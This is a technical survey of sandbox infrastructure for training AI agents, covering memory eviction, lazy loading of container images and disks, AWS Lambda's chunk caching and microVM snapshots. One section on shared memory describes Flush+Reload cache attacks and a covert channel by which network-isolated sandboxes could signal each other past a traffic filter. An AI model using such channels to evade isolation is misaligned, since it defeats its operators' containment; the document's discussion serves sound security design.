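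Moving a sandbox's memory to disk is worthwhile only if the sandbox stays idle long enough. It makes sense during a five-minute wait for a person's approval, but may not when the model replies within seconds. For long interruptions, a platform can save the whole guest to disk and stop it.

Evicting cached files can slow agents down because they often repeat commands. Zheng and colleagues found that 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other included at least three consecutive runs of the same test command. If the guest evicts the test libraries between two runs, the second run has to read them again, though it avoids the physical disk if the host still has them in its page cache.

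Li and colleagues designed TideSand, which uses containers, to keep such delays out of tool calls. It moves memory to disk only when more than 90% of the host's memory is in use. It then selects sandboxes that are waiting for the model, starting with those that hold the most memory, and sends the kernel a request to move 80% of each one's memory to disk. A proxy between the sandbox and the model holds back the next tool request while the memory is loaded back. To the agent, the model appears slower, but the tool runs at normal speed.

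Normal speed matters most when an agent is trying to make a program faster, because the agent uses measured running times to decide which changes to keep. Li and colleagues scored identical solutions to such tasks, taken from the AlgoTune benchmark, under different resource policies. When the host admitted sandboxes based on its current load and then let them compete for resources, scores were on average 77% higher than with reserved resources, with a standard deviation of 278%. With TideSand, they were 4% lower, with a standard deviation of 14%. Competition for processor cores also affected these scores, so memory alone can't explain the difference.

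### What shared memory can reveal

Sharing physical pages makes it easier for one guest to spy on another through the processor's caches. In an attack called Flush+Reload, a program removes part of a shared page from these caches, waits, and then times how long reading it again takes. A fast read suggests that another guest used that part in the meantime. An attacker who repeats this on a shared library can learn which functions another guest calls, and researchers have recovered encryption keys this way.

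The host's page cache reveals less detail. If a guest's first read of a rarely used file is fast, another guest has probably read that file already. This works even without DAX, as long as the guests' virtual disks use the same file on the host.

With read-only base images, a guest cannot change what its neighbours read, and it learns only about files they have in common. Some hosts search all guests' memory for identical pages and keep one copy of each, which can reveal more. Writing to a merged page takes longer because the host must first copy it, so a guest can test whether a neighbour's memory contains a page with particular contents.

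Two sandboxes without a network connection could also use shared pages to communicate. One would send a bit by either reading a page or not, and the other would receive it by timing its own read of that page. A guard that filters network traffic would not detect this.

Following Agache and colleagues' advice against sharing files between guests would rule out DeepSeek's largest memory saving. A platform that serves many customers could compromise by giving each customer its own copy of the base image, shared only among that customer's guests. The host would then need memory for one copy per customer, far less than one per guest if each customer runs many sandboxes on the same server.

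## Loading files on demand

When a burst of training requests reaches a server, most of the files that the new sandboxes need are stored elsewhere. Copying every image to the server first would take far longer than booting the sandboxes. Large platforms therefore often use lazy loading, in which a sandbox starts with a list of its files and the host fetches their contents when a program first reads them.

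### Downloading the whole image

The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry group, defines the standard format for container images. An OCI image is a stack of layers. Each layer is usually a gzip-compressed tar archive, which stores files one after another. A short manifest lists the layers and their sizes but not the files inside them. A host that needs one file has to download and decompress the whole layer to find it.

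Thompson, Mesard and colleagues (2026), in *Seekable OCI*, timed this process at Amazon for a 1.3 GB image of a Python web service. It took 20 seconds, including about 14 to download the layers and 5 to decompress them and write the files to disk. The service needed only about 80 MB of those files to start. With larger images, decompression can become the slowest step. Modal (2024), which runs customers' containers in the cloud, reports that decompression runs at around 80 MiB a second because it uses a single thread.

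The delay can cause a training run to lose some of its results. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for agent training, reports a median creation time of 17.4 seconds when a server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when the image was already there. In a check of 280 tasks, nine received no grade because of a two-minute limit that included the download. Public registries, the servers that distribute images, also limit how many requests they accept. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Prime Intellect set up its own registry for this reason, with more than 20,000 images of code repositories.

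Most of the downloaded data is never used. Huang and colleagues measured how much of their images DSec's containers read while running:

| Language | Image size | Share read | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.9 GB | 8.7% | 0.43 GB |
| Go | 4.1 GB | 13.3% | 0.55 GB |
| Java | 12.1 GB | 9.2% | 1.11 GB |
| JavaScript | 9.6 GB | 4.2% | 0.40 GB |
| Python | 6.0 GB | 6.0% | 0.36 GB |

Suppose 1,000 sandboxes with 6 GB Python images start on 160 servers. If every sandbox has its own image, downloading whole images moves 6,000 GB over the network, while lazy loading moves 360 GB. A cache on each server doesn't reduce either total, because no two sandboxes need the same files. If all 1,000 use the same image and read the same files, a server with a cache downloads the data only once, so the total falls to 960 GB for whole images and about 58 GB for lazy loading. DeepSeek's jobs are closer to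 the first case, since the few sandboxes that share an image will usually be on different servers.

An operator could also remove unused files from the images, which *The Cure is in the Cause* (2023) calls debloating. This is harder with agents because nobody knows in advance which files they will use. *Readie* (2026) examined the packages imported in 6,833 agent sessions and found that agents request new ones after their first turn, since they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. With lazy loading, all the files stay available, but the platform loads only those the agent reads.

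### One read, step by step

Modal serves its images through FUSE ("Filesystem in Userspace"), a part of the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary program provide a filesystem. The kernel passes requests to open and read files to that program, which can get the data from anywhere. Suppose that pytest runs in a sandbox on Modal and imports a library that the server has never loaded:

1. Before the sandbox starts, the host fetches an index of about 5 MB that lists the image's files and their metadata. This takes 1 to 100 ms, depending on where the index is, and mounting the filesystem takes another 2 ms.
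2. Python looks for the library in several directories. The FUSE program answers these lookups from the index, without using the network.
3. Python opens the file and reads it. If the data were already in the page cache, the kernel would return them itself. Here it has to forward the read to the FUSE program.
4. The FUSE program finds the file's hash in the index. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and Modal uses it as the file's address in storage.
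5. The program looks for that address on the server's SSD, then on a cache server in the same zone of the data centre, then in a regional content-delivery network and finally in object storage.
6. It passes the data to the kernel, which keeps them in the page cache, and stores a copy on the SSD for the next sandbox.

*How Modal speeds up container launches in the cloud* (Lu, 2024) calls the use of hashes as addresses "content-addressing". If two images contain the same file, both indexes give the same address, so the server needs only one copy. OCI images already use hashes this way for whole layers, but changing one small file changes the hash of its layer, so a server has to download the entire layer again.

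The receiver can also use a hash to check the data, by recomputing the hash and comparing the two. With an ordinary download, it can check a layer only after the whole layer has arrived. SOCI, the Amazon system that Thompson and colleagues describe, stores a separate hash for each section of a layer and checks each section before the application receives it.

The time a read takes depends mostly on where the data are. The last column below multiplies Modal's figures by 1,000, for a program that makes its reads one after another:

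| Location | One read | 1,000 reads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | up to 100 ns | 0.1 ms |
| Local SSD | 0.1 ms | 0.1 s |
| Cache server in the same zone | 1 ms | 1 s |
| Regional content-delivery network | 100 ms | 100 s |
| Object storage | 200 ms | 200 s |

The FUSE program receives requests for named files, so it could also serve as a guard, but it would miss any read served from the page cache.

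### How the image formats differ

Gzip makes it difficult to read a single file from a layer. A decompressor needs the preceding 32 KiB of output to decompress from any point, so it normally has to start at the beginning of the layer. The main lazy-loading systems solve this in different ways.

eStargz compresses each file separately and adds a table of contents to the layer. It also sorts the files by when the container will probably need them. If the container opens a file that has not arrived, it waits while eStargz requests that file from the registry. The drawback is that someone has to convert the image, which changes its hash. Any signature that a publisher made for the original then no longer matches.

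SOCI leaves the image unchanged and stores an index beside it. To build the index, a program scans each layer once and, at regular points, records the position in the compressed data and the 32 KiB a decompressor needs to start there. These points divide the layer into sections, and the index also records which section contains each file. To read a file, SOCI requests only that section, typically about 4 MiB, loads the saved 32 KiB into the decompressor and continues from there. Building an index took one to nine seconds for the images Thompson and colleagues tested, and the index adds 1–3% to the compressed size. The technique had been available since 2005 as an example program in zlib, a compression library, but developers of container systems generally assumed that gzip files could not be read this way.

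Nydus, developed at Alibaba and Ant Group, replaces the archives with its own format. It stores metadata separately from file contents and splits the contents into chunks that different images can share. Since 2022 it has also been able to build an external index for an ordinary image, as SOCI does.

DeepSeek converts its container images to EROFS, a read-only filesystem built into the Linux kernel. Each server downloads the metadata (file names, sizes and locations) to its local disk, while the file contents stay on 3FS, DeepSeek's distributed filesystem. 3FS is fast for large reads but slow for small scattered ones. Looking up paths takes many small reads, so DeepSeek serves those reads from the local disk. When a program reads file contents, the kernel combines neighbouring blocks into larger requests. Everything the sandbox writes goes to the server's local disk.

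| | Change to the OCI image | What a read fetches | Where the data stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | replaced by an index and separately stored files | file data, found by hash | caches and object storage |
| eStargz | layers compressed again | part of a file | registry |
| SOCI | none, an index beside it | a section of about 4 MiB | registry |
| Nydus | converted, or an index beside it | a chunk | registry or object storage |
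| EROFS on DSec | converted | neighbouring blocks | 3FS |

DSec's microVMs also use EROFS for base images and toolkits, which the guest mounts from read-only virtual disks. The microVMs' writable disks load on demand by block instead of by file.

### Layers that change separately

DSec's separate layers save as much rebuilding when a base image changes as when a toolkit does. In one week, its microVMs used two base images and 53,590 workspaces. If DeepSeek had packed each workspace with its base image, and half the workspaces used each base, a security fix in one base would mean rebuilding about 26,800 images. With separate layers, DeepSeek rebuilds one. For *m* base images and *N* workspaces, the number of builds falls from the order of *m* · *N* to the order of *m*.

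DSec combines the layers whenever a sandbox starts, using an overlay filesystem that merges the directories and sends writes to a separate layer. Huang and colleagues also considered mounting the workspace as an ordinary directory, but this would hide any files that the base image has at the same path. A read-only directory would also cause problems for programs that write next to their own code, as Python does when it saves compiled files in `__pycache__`. DeepSeek needed only 30 lines of code to make Docker, the program that runs its containers, insert extra layers when it creates a container. Each layer takes time to mount, so DeepSeek merges neighbouring ones in advance, up to a total of about 3 GB.

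This scheme does not guarantee that the layers will still work together after an upgrade. A workspace with packages compiled for Python 3.10 may fail on a base image upgraded to 3.11, so someone still has to test the combinations.

Another option is to pack the workspace and toolkits into a compressed archive and unpack it in every sandbox. Huang and colleagues compared this with mounted EROFS layers. They replaced the model with a recorded sequence of tool calls, so the runs differed only in how the files arrived. The tasks took 79 minutes with archives and 45 with mounted layers, and the archives caused about 5.5 times as much writing to disk.

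### Measured savings

Huang and colleagues tested lazy loading by starting 8,192 containers at once on ten servers, with a real evaluation workload and images of several gigabytes. They compared downloading full images from a registry, loading EROFS images on demand, and using images already on the servers. Full downloads delayed containers for the first 20 minutes, and the workload took more than 60 minutes. With lazy loading, it took about 35 minutes, the same as with images already on the servers.

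The full downloads wrote over 1,600 GB to each server's disk, while lazy loading wrote about 700 GB, or 57% less. But servers that already had the images also wrote about 600 GB, so most of the writing in the lazy run came from the containers' own work. The images added roughly 100 GB with lazy loading and 1,000 GB with full downloads. Storage may also explain part of the difference in time, because the full downloads came from a registry and the lazy reads came from 3FS, which DeepSeek built for high throughput.

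*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) compared Nydus with full downloads for starting containers from 100 images of software-repair tasks. Nydus cut network traffic from 21.6 GB to 1.59 GB, a reduction to about 7%, which is within the range DeepSeek measured. The median start time fell from 2.66 seconds to 1.57. The slowest start was 23 times faster, which matters more than the median when a whole batch has to wait for its last sandbox. Nydus did not speed up containers whose images were already on the server.

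A faster start shortens the average rollout only slightly. In 3,699 training rollouts at Huawei, setting up the sandbox took 21.6 seconds on average, or 2.3% of the total time, though setup took more than 275 seconds in one rollout out of a hundred. DeepSeek's workload finished so much sooner with on-demand loading because thousands of containers would otherwise have downloaded their images at once.

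Thompson and colleagues tested SOCI, which Amazon has offered to its cloud customers since 2023, on test servers. SOCI made the 1.3 GB image ready to mount in about 2.6 seconds instead of 20, and a 2.5 GB image in 2.7 seconds instead of 25. These times do not include the reads that follow, so the researchers also built a 1 GB image of 1,000 files and had the container read a set share of it before reporting that it was ready.

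| Share of the image read | SOCI | Full download |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 s | 16.6 s |
| 10% | 4.4 s | 16.6 s |
| 40% | 9.2 s | 16.6 s |
| 80% | 17.0 s | 16.6 s |
| 100% | 20.1 s | 16.6 s |

The two methods break even when a container reads about 80% of the data, well above the 4–13% that DSec's containers read. The full download used a single connection, so the break-even share would be lower on a host that downloads in parallel.

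### Slow first reads

Lazy loading can make a sandbox appear ready long before its files have arrived. Kliukovkin (2026), in *The Lazy Pod That Lies*, measured this with images that contained AI models. With eStargz, a server gave its first prediction after about 17 seconds whether the image held 2 GB or 140 GB, because the test model was small and the rest was filler. Full downloads took between 24.5 and 573 seconds. But when a program read all of a 14 GB image, the lazy reads took 105.3 seconds, compared with 72.4 seconds for the full download and start. At 2 GB, the lazy reads were quicker than the full download and start.

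eStargz delivered about 143 MB a second over a connection on which a plain download reached 518 MB a second, so the network was not the limit. It requested and decompressed each piece separately and passed the data through a FUSE program. *CoFS*, which proposes a faster filesystem for container images, also identifies passing data through an ordinary program as a weakness of lazy loading. Even when all the data were on the local disk, Kliukovkin found reads 3.5 times slower through eStargz than from an ordinary image, though he ran this test only twice with eStargz and once without. Thompson and colleagues detected no such slowdown with SOCI, but in their test the kernel served repeated reads from its page cache, so most reads never reached the FUSE program.

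SOCI also behaved differently in Kliukovkin's tests than its pull times suggest. A container with a 14 GB image took 60 to 73 seconds to become ready. By then SOCI had transferred practically the whole image, because it downloads the rest of an image in the background after mounting it.

A coding agent rarely reads its whole image, but one careless command can make it do so. If an agent searches every directory with `grep`, as one did on DSec, the host has to fetch the 94% of a Python image that the task doesn't need. At the speed Kliukovkin measured for eStargz, reading 6 GB would take about 42 seconds. The search would seem to hang, and the harness might stop it.

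Many small reads are a more common problem. According to Lu, importing the Python library scikit-learn makes 3,043 requests for file metadata and 1,073 to open files, and touches about 1,000 different files. If all 4,000 or so requests went to network storage at 2 ms each, the import would take about 8 seconds. With the metadata on the server, only the 1,000 files would have to come over the network, which would take about 2 seconds. Reading them from a local SSD would take about 0.1 seconds. The host cannot request everything at once, because Python has to run each module to determine which one to load next.

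Fetching more data than a program requested helps if the program later needs the extra data. Linux normally reads ahead by 128 KB, and Modal raised this to 32 MB. Modal also once released a version that read ahead by 1 GB, which caused severe delays because a small read could trigger a huge transfer. SOCI's sections have a similar effect, since a small file arrives with its neighbours. Thompson and colleagues measured 4.6 ms per fetch on a connection already in use, or about half a second for 100 files that each need a fetch. Platforms can avoid slow imports altogether by restoring the memory of a process that has already completed them.

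### When the files stop arriving

Unlike a sandbox that starts from a full download, one that loads files lazily still needs the registry while it runs, so it can lose access to its own programs halfway through a task. Thompson and colleagues disturbed the network while SOCI was loading images. When they dropped up to 20% of the packets, every load still succeeded, although loading took about twice as long at 20%. Some loads failed when they added more than 200 ms of delay. When they cut the connection, the container failed after 30 seconds. The researchers consider this correct, because the platform can then start the container on a healthy server. That works for a web service that keeps no data of its own, but an agent's sandbox contains edited files and running processes, which a new container would not have.

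SOCI's background download limits this risk to the time before the whole image has arrived. But it also transfers data the container never reads, which loses most of the saving in network traffic. On DSec, unread data stay on 3FS, so a container may need 3FS for as long as it runs.

Lazy loading can also fail while the network works normally. eStargz caches everything it fetches on the server's disk, and the version Kliukovkin tested had no setting to limit the cache's size. He gave the cache 92 GB of space and had a container read a 140 GB image. When the cache started almost empty, 67% of the image's 280 files could not be read. When data from other images already filled 95% of the space, 94% of the files could not be read. He tested each starting level only twice, on a single server. He could not reproduce the failure cleanly with SOCI, but he does not claim that SOCI is immune.

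Kubernetes, the system that managed these containers, did not detect the problem. In one test, after eStargz logged its first eight errors, the container kept passing every health check for the remaining 196 seconds. The check read only three of the 280 files, and Kliukovkin could not tell whether those first errors had damaged any file. Freeing disk space repaired a failed container while it was running. Restarting the eStargz program, which an administrator might well try first, made every later read fail permanently, and Kubernetes still listed the container as running. But when the disk was too full for an ordinary download, the container never became ready and Kubernetes reported the failed download.

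An agent's sandbox reads far less than 140 GB, but the cache collects data from every image the server uses. A DSec server starts about 18,750 sandboxes on an average day. If each sandbox read 0.36 GB that no other had read, the server would fetch 6.75 TB a day, and a cache that never deleted anything would soon fill the disk. DSec's containers read their image data through the kernel's page cache, and the kernel removes old data from it when it needs the memory.

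Du and colleagues found that Nydus ran a separate program for each image by default, and that these programs accumulated on the servers. They switched to one shared program per server, which uses fewer resources, but a crash in that program could affect every sandbox on the server.

A failed read looks like a broken package to the agent, which may spend several turns trying to reinstall software that was never faulty. In training, the tests then fail and the model gets a low reward because of a storage fault. Du and colleagues exclude attempts that end in an infrastructure failure (2.4% to 7.1% of the total, depending on the harness), and Senghaas and colleagues discard attempts whose sandbox fails. These filters work only if the platform notices the failure, and a read error in the output of a test command can easily look like the agent's mistake.

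## Loading disk blocks on demand

Most of the systems described so far load files on demand for containers. Many platforms instead give a microVM a virtual disk, and the guest's kernel runs an ordinary filesystem on it, often ext4, the standard one on Linux.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why DSec does this. First, its Firecracker machines lack virtio-fs, so they cannot use the merged file tree that DSec builds for containers. Second, some tasks start Docker containers inside the microVM. Docker normally stacks its image layers with an overlay filesystem, but it cannot do so in a directory that already belongs to another overlay, partly because both overlays would use the same whiteout markers for deleted files and the outer one would treat the inner one's markers as its own. DeepSeek therefore gives these guests a separate ext4 disk for Docker's data.

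Simpler platforms keep complete disk images on the host. In *Scaling Firecracker*, E2B, a company that runs sandboxes for agents, gives each guest a read-only system disk and its own writable ext4 disk. The writable disk is a "sparse" file, which appears to be 5 GB but takes up almost no space until the guest writes to it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) builds its system disk by merging the layers of a container image into one ext4 filesystem. It puts the agent's workspace on a read-only disk with an empty writable disk above it, so it can list the agent's changes by examining only the writable disk.

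A host can't keep complete copies of tens of thousands of different images. DSec's writable disks use OverlayBD, a format that stacks layers of blocks instead of layers of files and can load the blocks on demand. *DADI* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the format at Alibaba to start containers faster.

### One read, from the file to remote storage

Suppose that pytest opens `tests/test_api.py` on an OverlayBD disk for the first time, and that the disk's contents are on 3FS:

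1. The guest's ext4 follows the path to the file's inode. If the guest's page cache lacks a directory or inode on the way, ext4 has to read it from the disk by the route below.
2. The inode shows that the file starts at block 70,000. An ext4 block usually has 4 KiB, but virtio-blk, the standard for virtual disks, counts in sectors of 512 bytes. The guest's disk driver therefore requests eight sectors, starting at number 560,000, without naming the file.
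3. The driver puts the request in the ring it shares with Firecracker, and Firecracker reads the same position from a block device on the host.
4. This device has no hardware behind it. It uses ublk, a part of the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary program provide a disk, much as FUSE lets one provide a filesystem. If the host's page cache lacks the block, the kernel forwards the request to that program, the block server.
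5. The block server looks up the block in OverlayBD's index, which gives the layer that holds the newest copy and the position within it.
6. The server checks a cache on the host's local disk. If the data are not there, it fetches the surrounding 256 KiB from 3FS and stores them in the cache.
7. The data return through Firecracker to the guest's memory. The guest's kernel keeps them in its page cache, so a second read of the file normally never leaves the guest.

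The kernel and the block server communicate through io_uring, a pair of queues in memory that both can access. *ublk* (Garzarella and Maglione, 2023), a set of slides for a developers' conference, lists features that a disk emulated in software can offer, such as compression, snapshots and images that grow as needed. The drawback is that passing each request to a program and back takes extra work. Du (2023), in *[RFC] dm overlaybd*, proposed moving OverlayBD's lookup and decompression into the Linux kernel because they could run much more efficiently there.

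### Finding the newest copy of a block

An OverlayBD disk consists of read-only layers with a writable layer on top. Each layer contains only the blocks that changed while it was on top. The small disk below has three layers and 256 blocks of 4 KiB.

| Blocks | Layer 1 (oldest) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (writable) | Result of a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | has data | – | – | data from layer 1 |
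| 64–127 | has data | has data | – | data from layer 2 |
| 128–191 | has data | – | has data | data from layer 3 |
| 192–255 | – | – | – | zeros |

OverlayBD merges the layers' indexes into one sorted list of block ranges, each pointing to the newest data for that range. This avoids searching the layers one after another, which would take longer with every layer added. containerd's *Overlaybd*, which documents the open-source version, describes this index as a "linearized B+ tree", a search tree stored in one continuous piece of memory. The search uses processor instructions that can compare several block numbers at once.

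Now suppose the agent edits a file in blocks 70 to 73. OverlayBD writes these four blocks (16 KiB) to layer 3 and splits the second range in the index. Reads of blocks 70 to 73 now go to layer 3, while blocks 64 to 69 and 74 to 127 still come from layer 2. Layer 2 does not change, so other sandboxes can keep using it. The platform can later save the disk by making layer 3 read-only and adding a new writable layer.

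Deleting a file needs no whiteout. The guest's ext4 removes the name from the directory and marks the file's blocks as free, and OverlayBD stores these changes as writes to a few other blocks. The old contents stay in their layer. Even if the agent deletes a 1 GB file that it created, the writable layer doesn't shrink unless the guest also sends a discard request listing the freed blocks.

### Fetching 256 KiB to read 4 KiB

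Unlike the EROFS images that DSec uses for containers, an ext4 disk mixes metadata with the files' contents, so even looking up a path can require a small read, which 3FS handles slowly. DeepSeek reduces the number of these reads by always fetching chunks of 256 KiB. If the guest needs only one 4 KiB block, the host transfers 64 times as much data as requested, a ratio usually called "read amplification".

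If a request to 3FS takes 1 ms and the data then arrive at 1 GB a second, a 4 KiB read takes about 1.00 ms and a 256 KiB read about 1.26 ms. The larger read saves time as soon as the guest needs a second block from the same chunk.

A chunk fetched for one file's metadata is likely to include metadata the agent will need for other files. An ext4 inode, which stores a file's metadata, normally takes 256 bytes, so one chunk can hold 1,024 of them, and ext4 tries to place the inodes of files in the same directory close together. When an agent lists a source folder with file sizes and dates, a few fetches may therefore bring in everything the command needs.

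Fetching whole chunks is wasteful when reads are scattered. If a program reads 25,600 blocks (100 MiB) and each is in a different chunk, the host fetches 6.25 GiB. The unused data also takes up space in the local cache and may displace data that another sandbox needs.

DeepSeek keeps this cache on disk because memory is scarce on a server full of microVMs. When the host's kernel removes a chunk from its page cache, the block server can still read it from the local disk without fetching it from 3FS again.

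### AgentENV's local cache

DeepSeek's engineers published their block-storage code in the repository of another platform, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used AgentENV to train its model Kimi K3. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, that training used 51 million microVM sandboxes.

AgentENV also runs Firecracker and loads images through OverlayBD and ublk. According to kvcache-ai, AgentENV has grown to 1.5 million images in production. The images and saved sandboxes can be several orders of magnitude larger than a server's disk, so AgentENV uses the disk as a cache of limited size, keeping the data that sandboxes use often and deleting the rest from the disk.

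DSec's microVMs used about 58,500 disk images and snapshots in one week, totaling 50.9 TB, or an average of 0.87 GB each. At that average, 1.5 million images would take up 1.3 PB, about 380 times the 3.4 TB of local storage on each of DeepSeek's test servers for microVMs.

AgentENV can delete cached data safely because shared storage has the complete copy. If a sandbox needs the deleted data, the server has to fetch it again, so network speed limits how small the cache can be. According to a gmagazine article summarizing AgentENV's documentation, the developers ask for a connection to shared storage of at least 1 Gbit/s and recommend 10 Gbit/s. At 1 Gbit/s, a server can fetch about 480 chunks of 256 KiB a second. If 400 sandboxes started at once with an empty cache, each would get little more than one chunk a second.

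Data the agent writes is different because the server may hold the only copy. The platform can't delete it to make room, so the cache and the writable layers compete for the same disk. Sparse disks make this worse. If 800 microVMs each had a 5 GB writable disk of the kind E2B describes, they could write 4 TB in total, more than the 3.4 TB on one of DeepSeek's test servers. Limiting the cache's size does not prevent this, so the platform also has to limit how much the sandboxes write or start fewer of them on each server.

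There is less evidence about loading speed for OverlayBD disks than for EROFS images. DeepSeek's test with 8,192 containers on ten servers used only EROFS. Li, Yuan and colleagues started 10,000 containers within 4 seconds using Alibaba's system, but they ran only ten on each of 1,000 servers, compared with about 820 per server in DeepSeek's test.

In an example from Alibaba Cloud's *Accelerate container startup with on-demand image loading*, loading a 1.34 GB image of the web forum NodeBB on demand cut the download phase from 36 seconds to 4 and the total start time from 38 to 9. The rest of the start therefore took 5 seconds instead of 2, probably because the application had to wait for data as it read them.

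### AWS Lambda

Amazon had to solve a similar problem when Lambda began accepting container images of up to 10 GiB in 2020. Brooker, Danilov and colleagues (2023), in *On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda*, report that the service starts up to 15,000 containers a second for a single customer. Copying a full-size image for each one would require moving about 160 TB per second.

Amazon chose blocks over files for the same security reason it left shared folders out of Firecracker. Merging an image's layers on the host would have exposed even more code to customers' functions.

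When a customer uploads an image, Lambda merges its layers into one ext4 filesystem. An ordinary ext4 may place the same files in different blocks each time, because it handles several operations at once and records the current time. Amazon's modified version performs operations in a fixed order and uses fixed timestamps, so two images with the same base have identical blocks for the files they share.

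Lambda then divides the disk into 512 KiB chunks and stores identical chunks only once. Brooker and colleagues explain that smaller chunks would reveal more duplicates, since one changed block makes its whole chunk different, but larger chunks require fewer requests and less metadata, and load more data ahead of time. About 80% of uploads contain no new chunks, mostly because automated systems upload the same image again. Among the remaining uploads, the median share of new chunks is 2.5%.

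#### Sharing encrypted chunks

Encryption normally prevents this kind of sharing, because the same data encrypted with two customers' keys look completely different. Lambda uses "convergent encryption", which derives the key from the data:

1. Lambda computes a hash of the chunk and encrypts the chunk with that hash as the key. Identical chunks get the same key and produce the same encrypted data.
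2. It names the encrypted chunk after a hash of its encrypted contents and uploads it only if storage does not already have a chunk with that name.
3. It writes a manifest that lists the chunks of the image and their keys, and encrypts the keys with another key that belongs to the customer.

Only servers that run the customer's functions can decrypt the keys in the manifest. These servers check every downloaded chunk against the manifest to detect damaged or altered data. For a 16 GiB image, the manifest is less than 3 MiB. Lambda does not compress the chunks, partly because an attacker could infer something about a chunk's contents from its compressed size.

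If many functions depend on one stored chunk, losing it affects all of them. Lambda can limit the damage by mixing an extra value into the key and varying that value between data centres or over time. It then stores identical chunks with different values as separate copies.

#### Cache hits and slow reads

Lambda looks for a chunk first on the server that runs the function, then on cache servers in the same zone, and finally in Amazon's object storage, S3. Brooker and colleagues measured one large region for a week. The shares below are medians, so they don't add up to exactly 100%.

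| Location of the chunk | Share of loads | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Same server | 67% | under 0.1 ms |
| Cache servers in the zone | 32% | about 2.75 ms, including decryption |
| S3 | 0.06% | about 36 ms for the download |

With these figures, the average load takes about 1 ms, and the zone's cache accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that time. The times exclude reads the guest answers from its own page cache.

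Rare delays still affect many starts. If a function needs 1,000 chunks, the chance that at least one is among the slowest 0.1% is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Lambda therefore splits each cached chunk into four parts and computes a fifth from them, so any four of the five can rebuild the chunk. The server requests all five and uses the first four to arrive. This takes 25% more storage and requests, but one slow cache server no longer delays the read.

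Because hit rates are so high, S3 could receive up to 500 times its normal traffic from Lambda if the caches suddenly became empty. Loads would slow down and more functions would be waiting at once, which could keep the caches from refilling. Lambda limits this risk by rejecting new starts when too many functions are already running, and Amazon tests whether the service can start with empty caches.

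A program on the server stores writes on encrypted local storage instead of in these shared chunks. For each page of the disk, it keeps one bit that records whether the newest data are in local storage or in the original image. This is simpler than OverlayBD's index because Lambda has already merged the image's layers, so the newest data can be in only two places.

Lambda originally used FUSE to present the disk as a file to Firecracker. Each uncached read passed through the guest's kernel, Firecracker, the host's kernel and the FUSE program, and the host had to schedule four threads. Brooker and colleagues found that this slowed reads and made their timing uneven under load. They were replacing FUSE with a design that maps the disk's data into memory and fetches missing pages when Firecracker accesses them.

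#### Whether the results apply to agents

Lambda's cache hit rates depend on reuse. Its largest bursts tend to start many copies of a few images, whereas the median microVM image on DSec serves only one sandbox per job. Agent training is closer to Lambda's scheduled functions, which run at fixed times and usually need one sandbox each. Amazon found that these functions filled the caches with data that nobody would read again, so it chose an eviction method that considers several past uses of a chunk, not just the latest.

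Some agent workloads do reuse their images. In *Sandman*, each of Amazon's own training runs used only 24 to 88 task images. The engineers keep complete images on local disks because loading on demand would have required installing another component on every server. With DeepSeek's tens of thousands of workspaces, far fewer sandboxes would start on a server that already had their image.

### Files and blocks compared

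Both methods avoid downloading a whole image. They differ mainly in which kernel runs the filesystem.

| | Files on demand | Blocks on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | limited to what the host's file service supports | any filesystem that the guest's kernel supports |
| Looking up names and sizes | the host can keep all metadata locally | metadata are mixed with file data and may need remote reads |
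| Data that sandboxes can share | whole files or parts of them | disk layers or identical chunks |
| Changing one byte of a 1 GB file | an overlay copies the whole file | the disk stores a few changed blocks |
| Several sandboxes writing to the same data | possible with a shared folder | needs a filesystem designed for shared disks |

Duplicates can be easier to find when loading files than when loading blocks. Modal identifies files by their content, so it recognizes a shared file even if two images were built differently. With blocks, the same file may start at a different position in each image and be split into different chunks. Amazon had to modify ext4 to avoid this, and OverlayBD shares data only between disks that use the same layer.

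The saving on writes applies only to files already on the block-loaded disk. A DSec microVM still uses an overlay inside the guest, so if an agent changes one byte of a 1 GB file from the read-only system image, the guest first copies the whole file to the writable disk. OverlayBD then stores the full 1 GB, because the host receives the copy as ordinary block writes. A second change to the same file adds only the blocks that differ.

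Two guests also cannot safely write to the same ext4 disk. Each guest's kernel keeps directories and lists of free blocks in its own memory, so both could assign the same free block to different files. If several agents have to edit the same files, the platform must either use a file service or give each agent its own copy and merge the changes afterwards.

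## Saving and restoring a running sandbox

Loading files or blocks on demand gets a new sandbox running quickly, but the sandbox starts from the state of its image. After an hour's work, an agent's sandbox also has edited files, installed packages, a shell with its own variables and perhaps a test server with a database in memory. A platform has to save this state before it can stop the sandbox to free memory or return it to an earlier step. The saved copy, called a snapshot, may hold the disk, the memory or both.

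### What has to be saved together

A complete snapshot of a microVM consists of the guest's memory, the state of its virtual processors and emulated devices, and its disk. According to Firecracker's documentation, the VMM writes the first two to separate files, but the operator has to copy the disk.

These parts must come from the same moment. Suppose the agent saves `config.py` one second before the snapshot. The new contents are probably still only in the guest's page cache, so they are in the memory file but not on the disk. If an operator restores the guest's memory with a later version of the disk, the kernel's list of free blocks is out of date, and the kernel may overwrite another file. Virtuozzo's *Snapshot XML format*, which documents libvirt, a common library for managing virtual machines, warns that changing the disks between saving and restoring the memory is likely to corrupt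 data.

A platform with copy-on-write disks can save a guest in five steps:

1. It pauses the guest's virtual processors, so that memory and disk stop changing.
2. The VMM writes the processor and device state to a file.
3. The VMM writes the memory to another file.
4. The platform seals the disk's writable layer by making it read-only, and puts an empty layer on top for later writes.
5. It resumes the guest, or ends the VMM process to release the memory.

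Steps 2 to 4 could run in any order, because nothing changes while the guest is paused. After step 3, Firecracker guarantees only that the guest's disk writes have reached the host's filesystem, which may still hold them in its page cache. If the snapshot has to survive a power failure, the platform must also flush the disk files to storage.

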